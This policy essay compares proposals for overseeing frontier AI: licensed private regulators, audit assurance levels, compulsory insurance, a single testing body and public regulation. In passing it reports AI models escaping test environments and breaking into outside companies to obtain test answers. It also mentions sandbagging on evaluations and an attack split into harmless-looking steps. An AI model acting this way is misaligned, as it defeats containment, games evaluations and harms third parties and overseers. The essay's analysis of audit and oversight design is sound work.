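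He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly instead of passing them to an agency that is supposed to be technical, so he gives his licensing commission a narrow subject and few powers. An interest group gains less from influencing a commission that cannot write the rules.

This supports limiting a regulator's subject more than it supports leaving methods open. A statute could confine a regulator to physical injury and property damage and still prescribe every test. It also bears on methods because power over detail gives lobbyists something to ask for. A hospital association, for example, could try to turn a rule about medical evaluations into protection for its members. Private bodies would have that power too, and Ball's main protection is that a developer could leave a body that an outside interest had captured.

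The arrangement also might not last. Hadfield and Clark expect that after a serious accident, politicians would come under pressure to dictate details rather than just set goals. Developers who anticipated this might be less willing to cooperate with private regulators from the start.

### Two versions of the scheme

These arguments support two schemes that readers often treat as one. Fathom has since promoted a mixture of the two, which it describes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

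| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the required outcomes | Government, as the basis for granting licences | Nobody at first; lawmakers could add targets later | Government |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Why a developer would take part | The law requires it | Protection from tort claims over misuse | A trusted signal and more legal certainty |

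One of the two faults Hadfield and Clark want to fix in current AI law is a "technical deficit", meaning that the law does not give developers enough detail to act on. Canada's toy safety rules limit how quickly a doll's fabric may catch fire and how far the flame may travel in seven seconds. AI laws and guidelines call for systems to be fair or robust, but leave others to decide how to measure these qualities.

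That somebody is usually the developer or an industry standards organisation, which produces what Hadfield and Clark call a "democratic deficit", in which people whom voters cannot remove decide what society should accept. Most of the experts who write standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) work for companies that will adopt them, and the public has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 of ISO's AI standards. They see no great harm in private standards where everyone wants the same thing. In 1836, the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers, and everyone wanted to prevent riverboat explosions. But people disagree about what counts as discrimination by an algorithm, and engineers have no special authority to settle that question.

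They propose that elected governments choose the outcomes, which would address the democratic deficit. Competing private regulators would address the technical deficit by working out how to achieve those outcomes. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of them, which would guarantee that the regulators have customers and that no developer escapes regulation.

This version must assume that government can state an outcome and check whether it has been met. For self-driving cars, it can count accidents. Biological weapons are harder. In Hadfield and Clark's example, government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed company to attack its models to look for weaknesses. A group of experts would license these companies on the general principle that their work should justify "high confidence" that attackers could not use a model to make listed toxins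 more easily. The experts would decide what "high confidence" meant and refine the requirement as they gained experience.

Nobody can count attacks that have not happened, so the experts would have to judge each applicant largely by how it tests models. In the hardest cases, government would therefore still be assessing methods, but one applicant at a time rather than through a published list.

A government that prescribes only outcomes can still settle some of the choices that Alder and Birch dispute, if it chooses those outcomes carefully. Hadfield's example of an outcome for biological risk is that a model should not raise the danger above what existing non-AI tools allow. In the cyber example, the same wording would make the baseline the search engine rather than the older AI model, so the measured gain would be 16 percentage points instead of 4.

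Ball's version avoids the difficulty of stating outcomes in advance, but until lawmakers add targets, private bodies decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark call this a democratic deficit. The narrow scope of Ball's proposal partly answers that objection, since almost everyone agrees that AI should not injure people or destroy their property, just as everyone agreed that boilers should not. People would still disagree about how much inconvenience and expense to accept to prevent such harm.

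He also has to assume that harms will produce useful data, which requires them to be common enough to measure but mild enough for society to tolerate in the meantime. Online fraud may meet both conditions. An attack that cut off a country's electricity would not, because the scheme was supposed to prevent even the first such attack.

Finally, Ball presents his scheme as one for the transition to advanced AI. He thinks something quite different may suit the period afterwards, perhaps more extensive and perhaps much lighter, and that nobody can tell which because AI will change government as well. Lawmakers would therefore have to be able to replace his scheme when the time came. But he urges them to act soon because he thinks some older framework will otherwise become established, which implies that early arrangements are hard to replace. His own could be hard to replace too, since public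 choice economics predicts that the licensed bodies would lobby to keep their incomes and developers to keep their legal shield.

### Who makes the case now

Fathom has been involved in much of this advocacy. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper. He thanks Fathom's leaders in it but states that the views are his alone. In his newsletter essay, he disclosed that Fathom might pursue similar state policy. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. That removes one conflict of interest, but Fathom still advocates for a particular model and so is not a neutral judge of it.

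Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, and Hadfield argued in the summer of 2026 for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license IVOs. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) starts from two disclosures made that July. OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet, and that it had not noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield conclude that the public should not have to rely on companies to report their own failures, and that a market for independent verification would draw engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into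 the work.

The incidents are good evidence for outside checks and compulsory disclosure, but they have little bearing on who should choose the tests. Someone could draw the opposite lesson, that government should prescribe how developers isolate their test networks, which Alder and Birch would otherwise decide for themselves.

The same caution applies to Fathom's claim that a federal draft bill, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are converging on independent verification. A person can support independent verification and still want government to specify the methods in full. Fathom says the harder question is what verification should look like. It wants the developer, the tester and the standard-setter to be three separate parties, which is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal than to Ball's, in which private bodies both write the standards and check compliance.

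Hadfield is more candid about what could go wrong in her own 2026 paper, where she writes that the integrity of the model "rests entirely" on government's ability to regulate the private regulators. She thinks this is easier than regulating developers directly because there would be fewer regulators than developers, and the regulators would have to give government any data it demanded and would have reason to report rivals that cheated. A private regulator may be tempted to please its clients, but it loses all of them if government withdraws its licence.

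### The rules its supporters accept

All of these writers want some rules for private bodies. Ball's scheme includes rules on independence, licence review and revocation. Hadfield adds rules on conflicts of interest and on moving data so that a developer can change regulators without starting again. She and Clark would consider capping a regulator's share of the market. Nearly all of these are process rules, while the targets Hadfield and Clark want from the start are outcome-based.

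Ball also accepts measurable requirements. He complains that risk assessments for businesses that use AI add paperwork without clarifying what responsible use looks like, and would prefer regulators to develop "quantitative, objective standards". For frontier AI, he objects to government choosing methods before anyone has had a chance to compare them.

Even this line is hard to maintain once the commission starts revoking licences. Ball's essay describes a hypothetical case in which a lax private body certifies a developer whose model is vulnerable to a well-known attack. The developer has not used a reliable but expensive defence, and thieves steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. Investigators discover that the body had secretly agreed to overlook some of the developer's failings, and the body loses its licence.

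That case is easy because of the secret agreement. If the body had instead honestly judged the defence too expensive, the commission would have to decide whether a competent body would have required it. If the commission said yes, every other body would start requiring that defence. The commission would then have made a prescriptive rule without any formal power to do so, and the bodies would have learned of it only after the theft.

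The dispute is therefore about where prescription should stop, and much of an audit falls near that line. Requiring auditors to be independent is clearly a process rule, while requiring them to use a particular cyber range is clearly prescriptive. Rules that all bodies must interview staff, draw some samples at random, or report results in the same format are harder to classify.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, was one of the first people to question Ball on the details. He added comments to a copy of Ball's essay, Ball answered some of them, and they published the unfinished exchange as *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*. In it, Brundage finds the idea appealing in many ways and wants it to have a serious hearing, but he says they reached no conclusion and is not sure he endorses all of his own comments. He has since founded a non-profit, the AI Verification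 and Evaluation Research Institute. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss its plans for outside audits of frontier developers. Brundage's later paper on frontier AI auditing describes at length how audits should be done, which Ball would leave each body to decide.

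## The case for common rules on how audits are done

People who want common rules for auditors mostly agree with Ball that private organisations should do the work. Ball is a co-author of the fullest statement of their case, a January 2026 paper on how outsiders should audit frontier developers. Brundage led the paper from his institute, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), with several dozen contributors from METR, Apollo Research, Fathom and elsewhere. Being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim.

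The paper favours private auditors partly for Ball's reasons, such as that governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with AI. It adds that governments will already have a great deal of power over AI, and that private auditing would keep some of the oversight outside government. But it calls for shared rules on who may audit, what auditors may see, how independent they must be and what their verdict means. If each body settles these matters for itself, outsiders can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

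The idea of common audit rules is older than the current bills. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes a 2021 plan by the researcher Deborah Raji for a board that would certify auditors of algorithms and set standards for their work. Certified auditors would have had a legal right to companies' data.

### What counts as an audit

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, which may come from regulations, industry practice or the company's own safety policy. Both activities require deep, secure access to non-public information, so testing a chatbot through its public website does not count as auditing, however good the tests are. They found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and that nobody was yet doing frontier AI auditing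 in this full sense.

The definition is useful only if there is a standard worth checking. The paper acknowledges that existing regulations mostly require companies to have some safety policy and set few requirements for its contents. A developer that promises very little can therefore pass by keeping those promises.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor judges a whole company by one part of it. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's main chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. The developer may also offer business partners a preview version with looser safeguards, which the auditor never saw. The chatbot may become more dangerous a week later if the developer connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter without changing the underlying model. A customer may build it into an agent that splits an attack into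 harmless-looking steps, each of which the model will carry out. A thief who copies the model from a poorly secured server can run it with no safeguards. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

Under one proposal, the lead auditor would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. If a developer can't account for a large share of its computing power, it may have trained a model that the auditor doesn't know about. Examining governance helps the auditor judge how far to trust the rest of the evidence, because a safety report is more credible if its writer had no reason to please the manager who wanted to release the model.

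These examples show that auditors should be careful about drawing conclusions about a whole company from one product. They don't show that every audit has to examine everything, and the paper allows narrow audits if the auditor explains how the findings relate to the rest of the company. But New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

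### The four AI Assurance Levels

Since no audit can check everything, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much checking supports a conclusion. The levels grade the auditor's confidence, not the developer's safety, so an auditor working at the third level could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length of audit | Rough cost | Forecast in January 2026 of when it would be possible |
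|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Several months or longer | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

At level 1, the auditor examines one system. The developer provides several versions of the model, lets the auditor switch off safety filters and read the model's chains of thought, and supplies an organisation chart, some internal documents and written statements about training. With that, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. In the cyber example, the auditor could fairly conclude that three weeks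 of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of attack. The auditor could not say whether staff follow the written policy, whether the company has other models, or whether anyone is hiding something.

The authors count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at this level, although METR has been wary of the word "audit" and some of its staff are co-authors. They also admit that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other professions. It doesn't fit their own definition well either, because the access is fairly shallow.

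A level 2 auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence. The developer gives the auditor access to part of the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of how it allocated computing power, and information about past incidents. The auditor interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's own evaluations, and checks that the model being examined is the one customers are using. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This work can expose negligence, selective reporting of results, and policies that staff ignore. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't lying, so a secret training run could go unnoticed.

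At level 3, the lead auditor stays for years and can examine any system, process or decision. The developer gives the auditor full access to its models, training data and internal messages about safety. Software alerts the auditor to changes, and the auditor reviews major training runs and releases as they happen. This should catch most concealment, including any large undisclosed training run if the records of computing power are good enough. It would not satisfy someone who thinks the developer would take every chance to cheat, because such a developer might tamper with the monitoring.

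Level 4 is meant for that sceptic, and for purposes such as checking that the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections, whistleblowers can earn rewards, and inspectors take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Even then, a company could evade detection with a method nobody had thought of.

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI because it is the highest level that auditors had already achieved. For the most advanced developers, they recommend level 2 as a near-term goal, because these companies will usually be the first to create a new danger and a level 1 audit reveals little about a company beyond the system audited. They suggest that "most advanced" might mean having built, within the past year, a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They decline to prescribe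 much more.

The July 2026 disclosures illustrate the difference between the two levels. Anthropic had failed to notice for months that its models had broken into three outside companies during testing. An auditor who spent three weeks on a released model would have had no reason to see the records of those tests. One who sampled the testing logs might have found the break-ins, but could easily have missed them. This supports making the higher level the goal for leading developers, but nobody has measured how many faults auditors find or miss at each level. The paper calls its descriptions of the levels preliminary sketches and recommends further policy research to specify them more rigorously.

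### Two certificates for one developer

Suppose two auditors, Alder and Birch, both certify the same developer against a standard on cyber misuse. In March, Alder reads the monitoring policy, accepts a signed statement that staff follow it, and tests the main chatbot for three weeks. Birch spends five months sampling account records, interviewing the night shift, and carrying out other checks. It finds that the monitoring software doesn't cover the preview version for business partners. The developer fixes this, and Birch checks the fix before issuing its certificate in August. Both certificates contain the same single sentence, stating that the developer meets the standard.

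In April, a hospital group buys the preview version. Its purchasing department sees Alder's certificate and wrongly infers that somebody has checked that version's monitoring.

Some invented figures show how little that certificate is worth. Suppose that 20 in every 100 developers have a serious hidden gap of this kind, that Alder's method finds one gap in ten and Birch's finds eight in ten, and that neither body fails a sound developer. Alder would pass 98 of the 100, including 18 with a gap. Birch would pass 84, including four with a gap. Without a certificate to go on, a buyer would face a 20% chance that a developer had a hidden gap. Alder's certificate reduces that to about 18%, and Birch's to about 5%. If the two certificates look alike, the buyer cannot tell which reduction it is getting.

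A court could make a more serious mistake. Suppose a criminal uses the preview version to attack a company in May, and the company sues the developer. If the law gave certified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, Alder's files would contain nothing to rebut it, because Alder never asked for the account records. A judge might even take the absence of bad findings as a sign of good conduct. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing". They think almost everyone would be worse off if developers received a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. They think a shield is best justified for misuse that a developer could not plausibly have prevented even by following best practice, which is narrower than the protection Ball proposes.

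The licensing authority could also be misled. Birch has reported a serious fault and Alder has reported none, so Alder's clients look safer. An official might also treat the two certificates as independent confirmation of the same fact, even though Alder relied largely on what the developer told it.

Much of this is easy to prevent. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state what the auditor examined and left out, the assurance level, the conclusions and any reservations, and the reasoning behind them. The developer could publish a summary if the auditor attested that it was fair. If Alder's certificate were marked "level 1, main chatbot only", the hospital would at least know what to ask. Bodies could adopt such a label without agreeing on a single test, which makes this the most persuasive part of the case for common rules.

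A label won't help readers who ignore it. Financial auditing, for example, has an "expectations gap", in which the public still believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their job as more limited.

### The professional auditors' complaint

In November 2026, two people from established audit firms objected that the White House Accord, in which six companies promised to bring in outside auditors, does not define who qualifies as an auditor. Desai, chief executive of Schellman, pointed out that it also does not define independence and has no rules on conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. The timetable adds to the problem because, as Stan reported, the companies are due to hire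 auditors a month before their own minimum standards for safety controls must be in place.

The same omission appeared in the voluntary safety commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Fortune (2023) noted that some of these called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology.

Desai asks for minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of the quality of assessors' work. Reports would have to state their scope, limits and important findings. She thinks accreditation would help where appropriate. She also argues that people who understand models and people who understand corporate controls can both contribute, but that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues would handle this by having a lead auditor hire specialists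 and take responsibility for the whole audit.

Patrick Sullivan, a vice-president at the audit firm A-LIGN, made a similar complaint three days later in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He calls for rules for auditors like himself because, he argues, a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. His fear is easy to understand given the cost estimates for the assurance levels. If Alder charges $400,000 and Birch charges $1 million for certificates that look the same, a developer that wants only the certificate will choose Alder.

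Both firms would gain from such rules. A-LIGN, like Schellman, sells this kind of work, and its *Patrick Sullivan* profile page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its services. The gap in the Accord exists regardless of who points it out, so the firms' interest is less relevant to the complaint than to the proposed remedy. Accreditation, in particular, would be easier for Schellman to obtain than for a new competitor.

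### Box-ticking and the advantage of size

Opponents of detailed rules can reply that auditors will follow the rules instead of looking for danger. Brundage and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to meet a measure start to aim at it and lose sight of its purpose. If every auditor had to use the same published cyber range, developers could train their models to behave well on that range. But loose rules could let developers shop around for an auditor who gives the answer they want.

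One proposed solution is to fix the general goals and let the practices change. Auditors would choose their own metrics, methods of drawing out a model's abilities, and criteria for success. They could keep their test questions private, and developers would promise not to look at them or train on them. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would write standards subject to government approval, inspect auditors' work, and withdraw accreditation from auditors whose work was poor.

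The paper models its proposed oversight body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Congress created the board after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, yet the paper reports that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest and with a focus on procedure that can miss wider problems. So an oversight body may be necessary, but this example gives little reason to think it would stop auditors from focusing too narrowly on procedure.

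The other common objection is that detailed rules favour large companies. A $1 million audit is a much greater burden for a start-up than for Google. The recommended levels reduce this problem somewhat, since only the leading developers would need level 2. But Brundage and colleagues count any general-purpose system within a year of the best as frontier AI, so a small company 11 months behind would still have to pay at least $300,000. Desai also warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller firms, and wants expectations to match the risk.

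Rules on independence could also favour large audit firms. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Six companies signed the Accord. A specialist firm that audited only those six would exceed either limit, because even if they all paid the same, each would provide nearly 17% of its fees. A large accounting firm with thousands of other clients would not have this problem. Because of this, the paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit. It also proposes letting people without accreditation do technical work under an accredited lead auditor, and training academic researchers to take part.

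The objection about size is therefore strongest against rules on accreditation and income. It is weak against a rule that a report must state its scope, because following that rule costs a small firm almost nothing.

### Which of these rules would fix the tests

Most of this camp's proposals concern how auditors organise themselves and report. Some would also set rules for how auditors test.

| Proposed rule | Kind of rule |
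|---|---|
| Disclose financial ties, and bar lead auditors from holding a client's shares | Process |
| Require a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors | Process |
| Count it against a developer if it refuses access without good reason | Process |
| State the scope, assurance level and reservations in every report | Process |
| Record the planned tests and the criteria for success before seeing any results | Process; the auditor still chooses the tests |
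| At level 2, repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations | Partly prescriptive; the auditor chooses which ones |
| At level 4, use tamper-evident logs and take sample chips apart | Prescriptive |
| Apply common criteria for what counts as enough evidence of safety | Prescriptive if the criteria are detailed |

Higher assurance levels prescribe more of the audit's method. A level 1 auditor can use almost any reasonable test, whereas level 4 comes with a list of techniques, because an auditor who has to rule out deception can't leave obvious ways to achieve it. A legislature that made level 2 compulsory would write the auditor's access and a few steps into law, while making level 4 compulsory would do the same for much of the audit.

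It is harder to decide where common criteria belong, and the argument for comparable certificates also supports them. Suppose Alder improves, and both bodies now issue level 2 certificates based on identical access. In the earlier uplift study, the new model added 4 percentage points compared with an older model and 16 compared with a search engine. If Alder uses the older model as its baseline, Birch uses the search engine, and the threshold is 10 points, the model passes Alder's test and fails Birch's. The hospital can tell from the label that both bodies examined the model equally closely, but not that they used different baselines.

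Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply predefined criteria so that audits can be compared, but acknowledge that nobody has yet written detailed enough criteria. Criteria that set the baseline and the threshold would make the two certificates comparable, but would also remove two choices that Ball wants to leave to the bodies. A milder rule would require each body to print its baseline and threshold on the certificate. An insurer with its own AI specialists could use that information well, but a hospital's purchasing department probably could not.

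## The case for insurers, a single testing body or a public regulator

Common rules would make certificates easier to compare, but in most of the schemes so far the developer would still choose and pay the body that certifies it. Critics of that arrangement would give the work to insurers, one testing body for the whole industry, or government.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that letting developers choose which private body certifies them is a design flaw. A body that wants repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, and a developer that shops around will find the most lenient one. Weil doubts that licensing the bodies would solve this, because officials would need expertise to tell a lenient certificate from a sound one, and their lack of that expertise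 was the reason for using private bodies.

Supporters of private certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which charges manufacturers to test their electrical goods. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest assessments because they paid when buildings burned. Weil thinks charging manufacturers works today because the people who buy the goods are usually the ones a fault would hurt, so they insist on proper tests. But a frontier model can harm people and companies that have no contract with its developer, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

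Weil would therefore make frontier developers carry liability insurance, as nearly every American state does with car owners. Government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. The insurer would do the work of a private governance body, using its own specialists or a testing firm it hired, and would write its safety conditions into the policy. The developer would get no safe harbour, so victims could still sue, and the insurer would have to pay.

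An insurer could reward care with lower premiums. Suppose it sells a developer $500 million of cover and puts the chance of a claim for the full amount at 2% a year. Its expected payout is $10 million a year, and after adding 30% for costs and profit it charges $13 million. The developer could halve the risk by spending $3 million a year on isolating its test networks. If the insurer agrees that this works, the premium falls to $6.5 million and the developer is $3.5 million a year better off. A developer that already held a certificate would get no extra legal protection for the same spending.

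The insurer can offer that discount only if it can tell whether the isolation works, so it needs to choose its own tests. If a statute made every insurer set premiums by the same cyber range, an insurer that found a better way to predict break-ins couldn't use it. With that freedom, it could offer careful developers lower premiums than its rivals did, leaving its rivals to insure the careless ones. It could also keep its tests current, since commercial liability policies usually run for a year. Weil would have the insurer reassess a developer sooner after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights. The insurer would charge more where the danger was unclear, which would give developers a reason to let it investigate.

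Insurers have priced new dangers before without a long record of losses. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of American nuclear power. By the 1970s, its insurers expected one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. Trout, who now works for the AI Underwriting Company, thinks even crude premiums would help. An insurer that knew only how widely a developer deployed its models would still charge more for wider deployment, so the developer would pay something in advance for harm it might cause later.

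### What insurers cannot see or cannot pay for

More than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), and state commissioners have approved over 80% of such requests. Gregory Allen, who wrote the paper, thinks the most basic problem is that insurers can't observe the risk. They don't know which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its safeguards exist. A customer may become careless once it has cover, and the customers most eager to buy cover may be the most dangerous.

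Most of these exclusions concern businesses that use AI, so they are only indirect evidence about insuring the few companies that build frontier models. But those companies also have trouble getting enough cover. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright dispute. An analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, also found that insurers cannot properly evaluate frontier models when developers restrict access to them.

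Compulsory insurance would help insurers get access, because a developer that needed a policy to operate would have to show the insurer what it asked to see. However, Weil accepts that a developer that could not afford the premium might have to slow down or change course. Insurers would also remain free to refuse cover, and if none would sell it at any price, the requirement would amount to a ban. Legislators would then probably come under pressure to lower the minimum cover required until an insurer offered a policy.

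The insurer's incentive to test is also weaker when claims are rare. If the risk of a claim is 2% a year, an insurer has a 90% chance of going five years without one. A rival that skipped the testing and charged $8 million instead of $13 million would probably look like the better business throughout. Cyber insurers similarly competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements remained shallow and inconsistently enforced, according to research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS describes. Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan clients' systems continuously and to insist on basic controls such as multi-factor authentication.

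Catastrophes are a harder problem because an insurer can't lose more than it has, and usually promises to pay much less than that. Suppose the developer in the example also has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the policy pays no more than $500 million, so the premium would reflect an expected payout of only $500,000, or half a percent of the expected harm.

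Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect such risks. He would make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He suggests that all frontier developers could have to share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose adding catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. But Weil would also keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. At least for the worst dangers, this would require officials who understand AI, which his scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

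He also answers that the precautions against ordinary losses are largely the same as those against disasters. This is convincing for the July break-ins, since better containment would reduce both small and large losses from escaped models. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a developer could reduce insurance claims for fraud and bad advice without making its model any less useful to someone trying to grow a pathogen.

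Allen's remedy is to license IVOs, which would show insurers what they can't see for themselves. In reply to Weil, he argues that IVOs would hold a public licence, that some state bills would stop their staff from owning shares in the companies they verify, and that an insurer relying on their work would still have its own money at risk. The last point is the strongest, because an insurer that lost money on Alder's certificates could stop accepting them, whereas a ban on shareholdings doesn't change who picks the certifier. Certifiers and insurers could therefore work together, with the insurers deciding whose tests to trust. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, paid for Allen's analysis.

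Large developers might try to insure themselves instead. Google, Microsoft and Meta already use captives, insurance companies owned by the business they insure, but a captive is a weak check on its owner. Trout would prefer a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by all its policyholders. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026), which Trout co-wrote, describes a mutual that would enforce standards, have AI companies review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research. No single developer would control it, but if most joined, one organisation would set safety conditions for nearly the whole industry.

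### One testing body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a single standards body with the technical ability to test every frontier model. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the new body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

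The body would develop the tests and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on those that matter for national security. A model would count as frontier if it scored above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market, whichever country it came from and whether or not its weights were open.

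Hassabis would have the body update its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replace any that had become too easy. Developers would help write the early ones. Later the body would write its own "held-out tests", which developers could not see and so could not train their models to pass. Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would need well-paid specialists and a lot of computing power. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board.

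Birch's uplift study shows how pooling resources could make estimates more precise. With 50 novices in each group, the new model's gain over a search engine was probably between 1 and 31 percentage points. If three bodies each ran a study of that size, each would get a similarly wide interval. One body with all their participants would have 150 in each group, and the same measured gain would have an interval of about 7 to 25 points. That still would not rule out a gain of 20 points, the threshold in the example. Ruling it out would take about 740 people in each group, which only a large, well-funded body could manage, and probably not within 30 days.

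A single body would also use the same baseline for every developer, so the hospital group from the previous example could compare developers' results. It would keep specialists in one organisation instead of spreading them across rivals, and it could warn every developer about a new jailbreak. Hassabis thinks the body could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the risks became serious enough. Competing certifiers would struggle to do that, because a developer could switch certifiers if told to slow down.

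A single testing body would leave developers and the public without a second opinion. If the body used a search engine as its baseline when it should have used an older AI model, every result would contain the same mistake, and a larger study would not correct it. With several bodies, a contrary result from Alder would at least prompt people to look for the reason. Secret tests make such errors even harder for outsiders to find. Hassabis wants third-party auditors to help with assessments and develop new tests, which would restore some variety, especially if they could publish results that contradicted the body's own. But the body would still have no rival, so a developer that found its rules needlessly expensive could not switch to another.

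The proposal quickly won support, including from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic broadly agreed on independent testing and on a body that could limit access to systems it considered too dangerous.

By September, the three companies were planning to go ahead without federal supervision. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The plan for a partnership with government had stalled, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The new body would set qualifications for auditors and turn the companies' voluntary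 safety promises into practical standards, but its planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself.

The comparison with FINRA is much weaker without federal supervision, because a public agency can overrule FINRA. Unless the three companies give up control of the new body, they will supervise tests that they also have to take. They could also shape standards that customers and governments later expect smaller competitors and open-weight developers to meet.

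### A public regulator

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, agrees with much of Ball's proposal and wants markets to guide AI where they can. But in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, he objects that government would still need most of the same skills.

Ball's scheme relies on a developer's fear of being sued after it releases a model. Leicht doubts that this fear would restrain a company that believed its next model would transform the world. The company might leave the scheme before release, and the private body would have no power to stop it. Government could have that power, but to recognise such a model, officials would need to have studied earlier ones, so they would be doing much of the same work as Alder and Birch.

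Leicht could accept the duplication. He worries more that if private bodies handle everyday problems, politicians will have less reason to pay for public expertise, and that expertise will decline before an emergency requires it. In his longer essay, The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, he concludes that private governance should happen only alongside "serious maintenance and expansion" of the state's capacity.

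The first objection applies mainly to voluntary schemes, since a developer could not leave the scheme Hadfield and Clark propose. The evidence for the second is mixed. The US testing centre was short of money and leadership before any licensed private body could take over its work, so public expertise can decline even without private governance. But if a private scheme seemed to be working, Congress would have another excuse to keep underfunding the centre.

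Leicht also thinks private governance would fit badly once government treated AI as a matter of national security. A developer could plausibly claim that its secrets were too sensitive to show a private auditor, but would find that harder to claim to the government. The leading developers might then make their own arrangements with officials while everyone else followed the private bodies' rules. Or government might require the bodies to meet expensive security standards. If Alder could afford secure premises and Birch could not, Alder would have no competitor left, and officials would in effect have chosen the regulator.

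Events in 2026 support his concern. Axios reports that fears about cyberattacks led American officials to improvise regulation twice that summer, first for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CSIS notes that the administration used export controls in the Anthropic case. A certificate from a private body would probably not have settled either matter.

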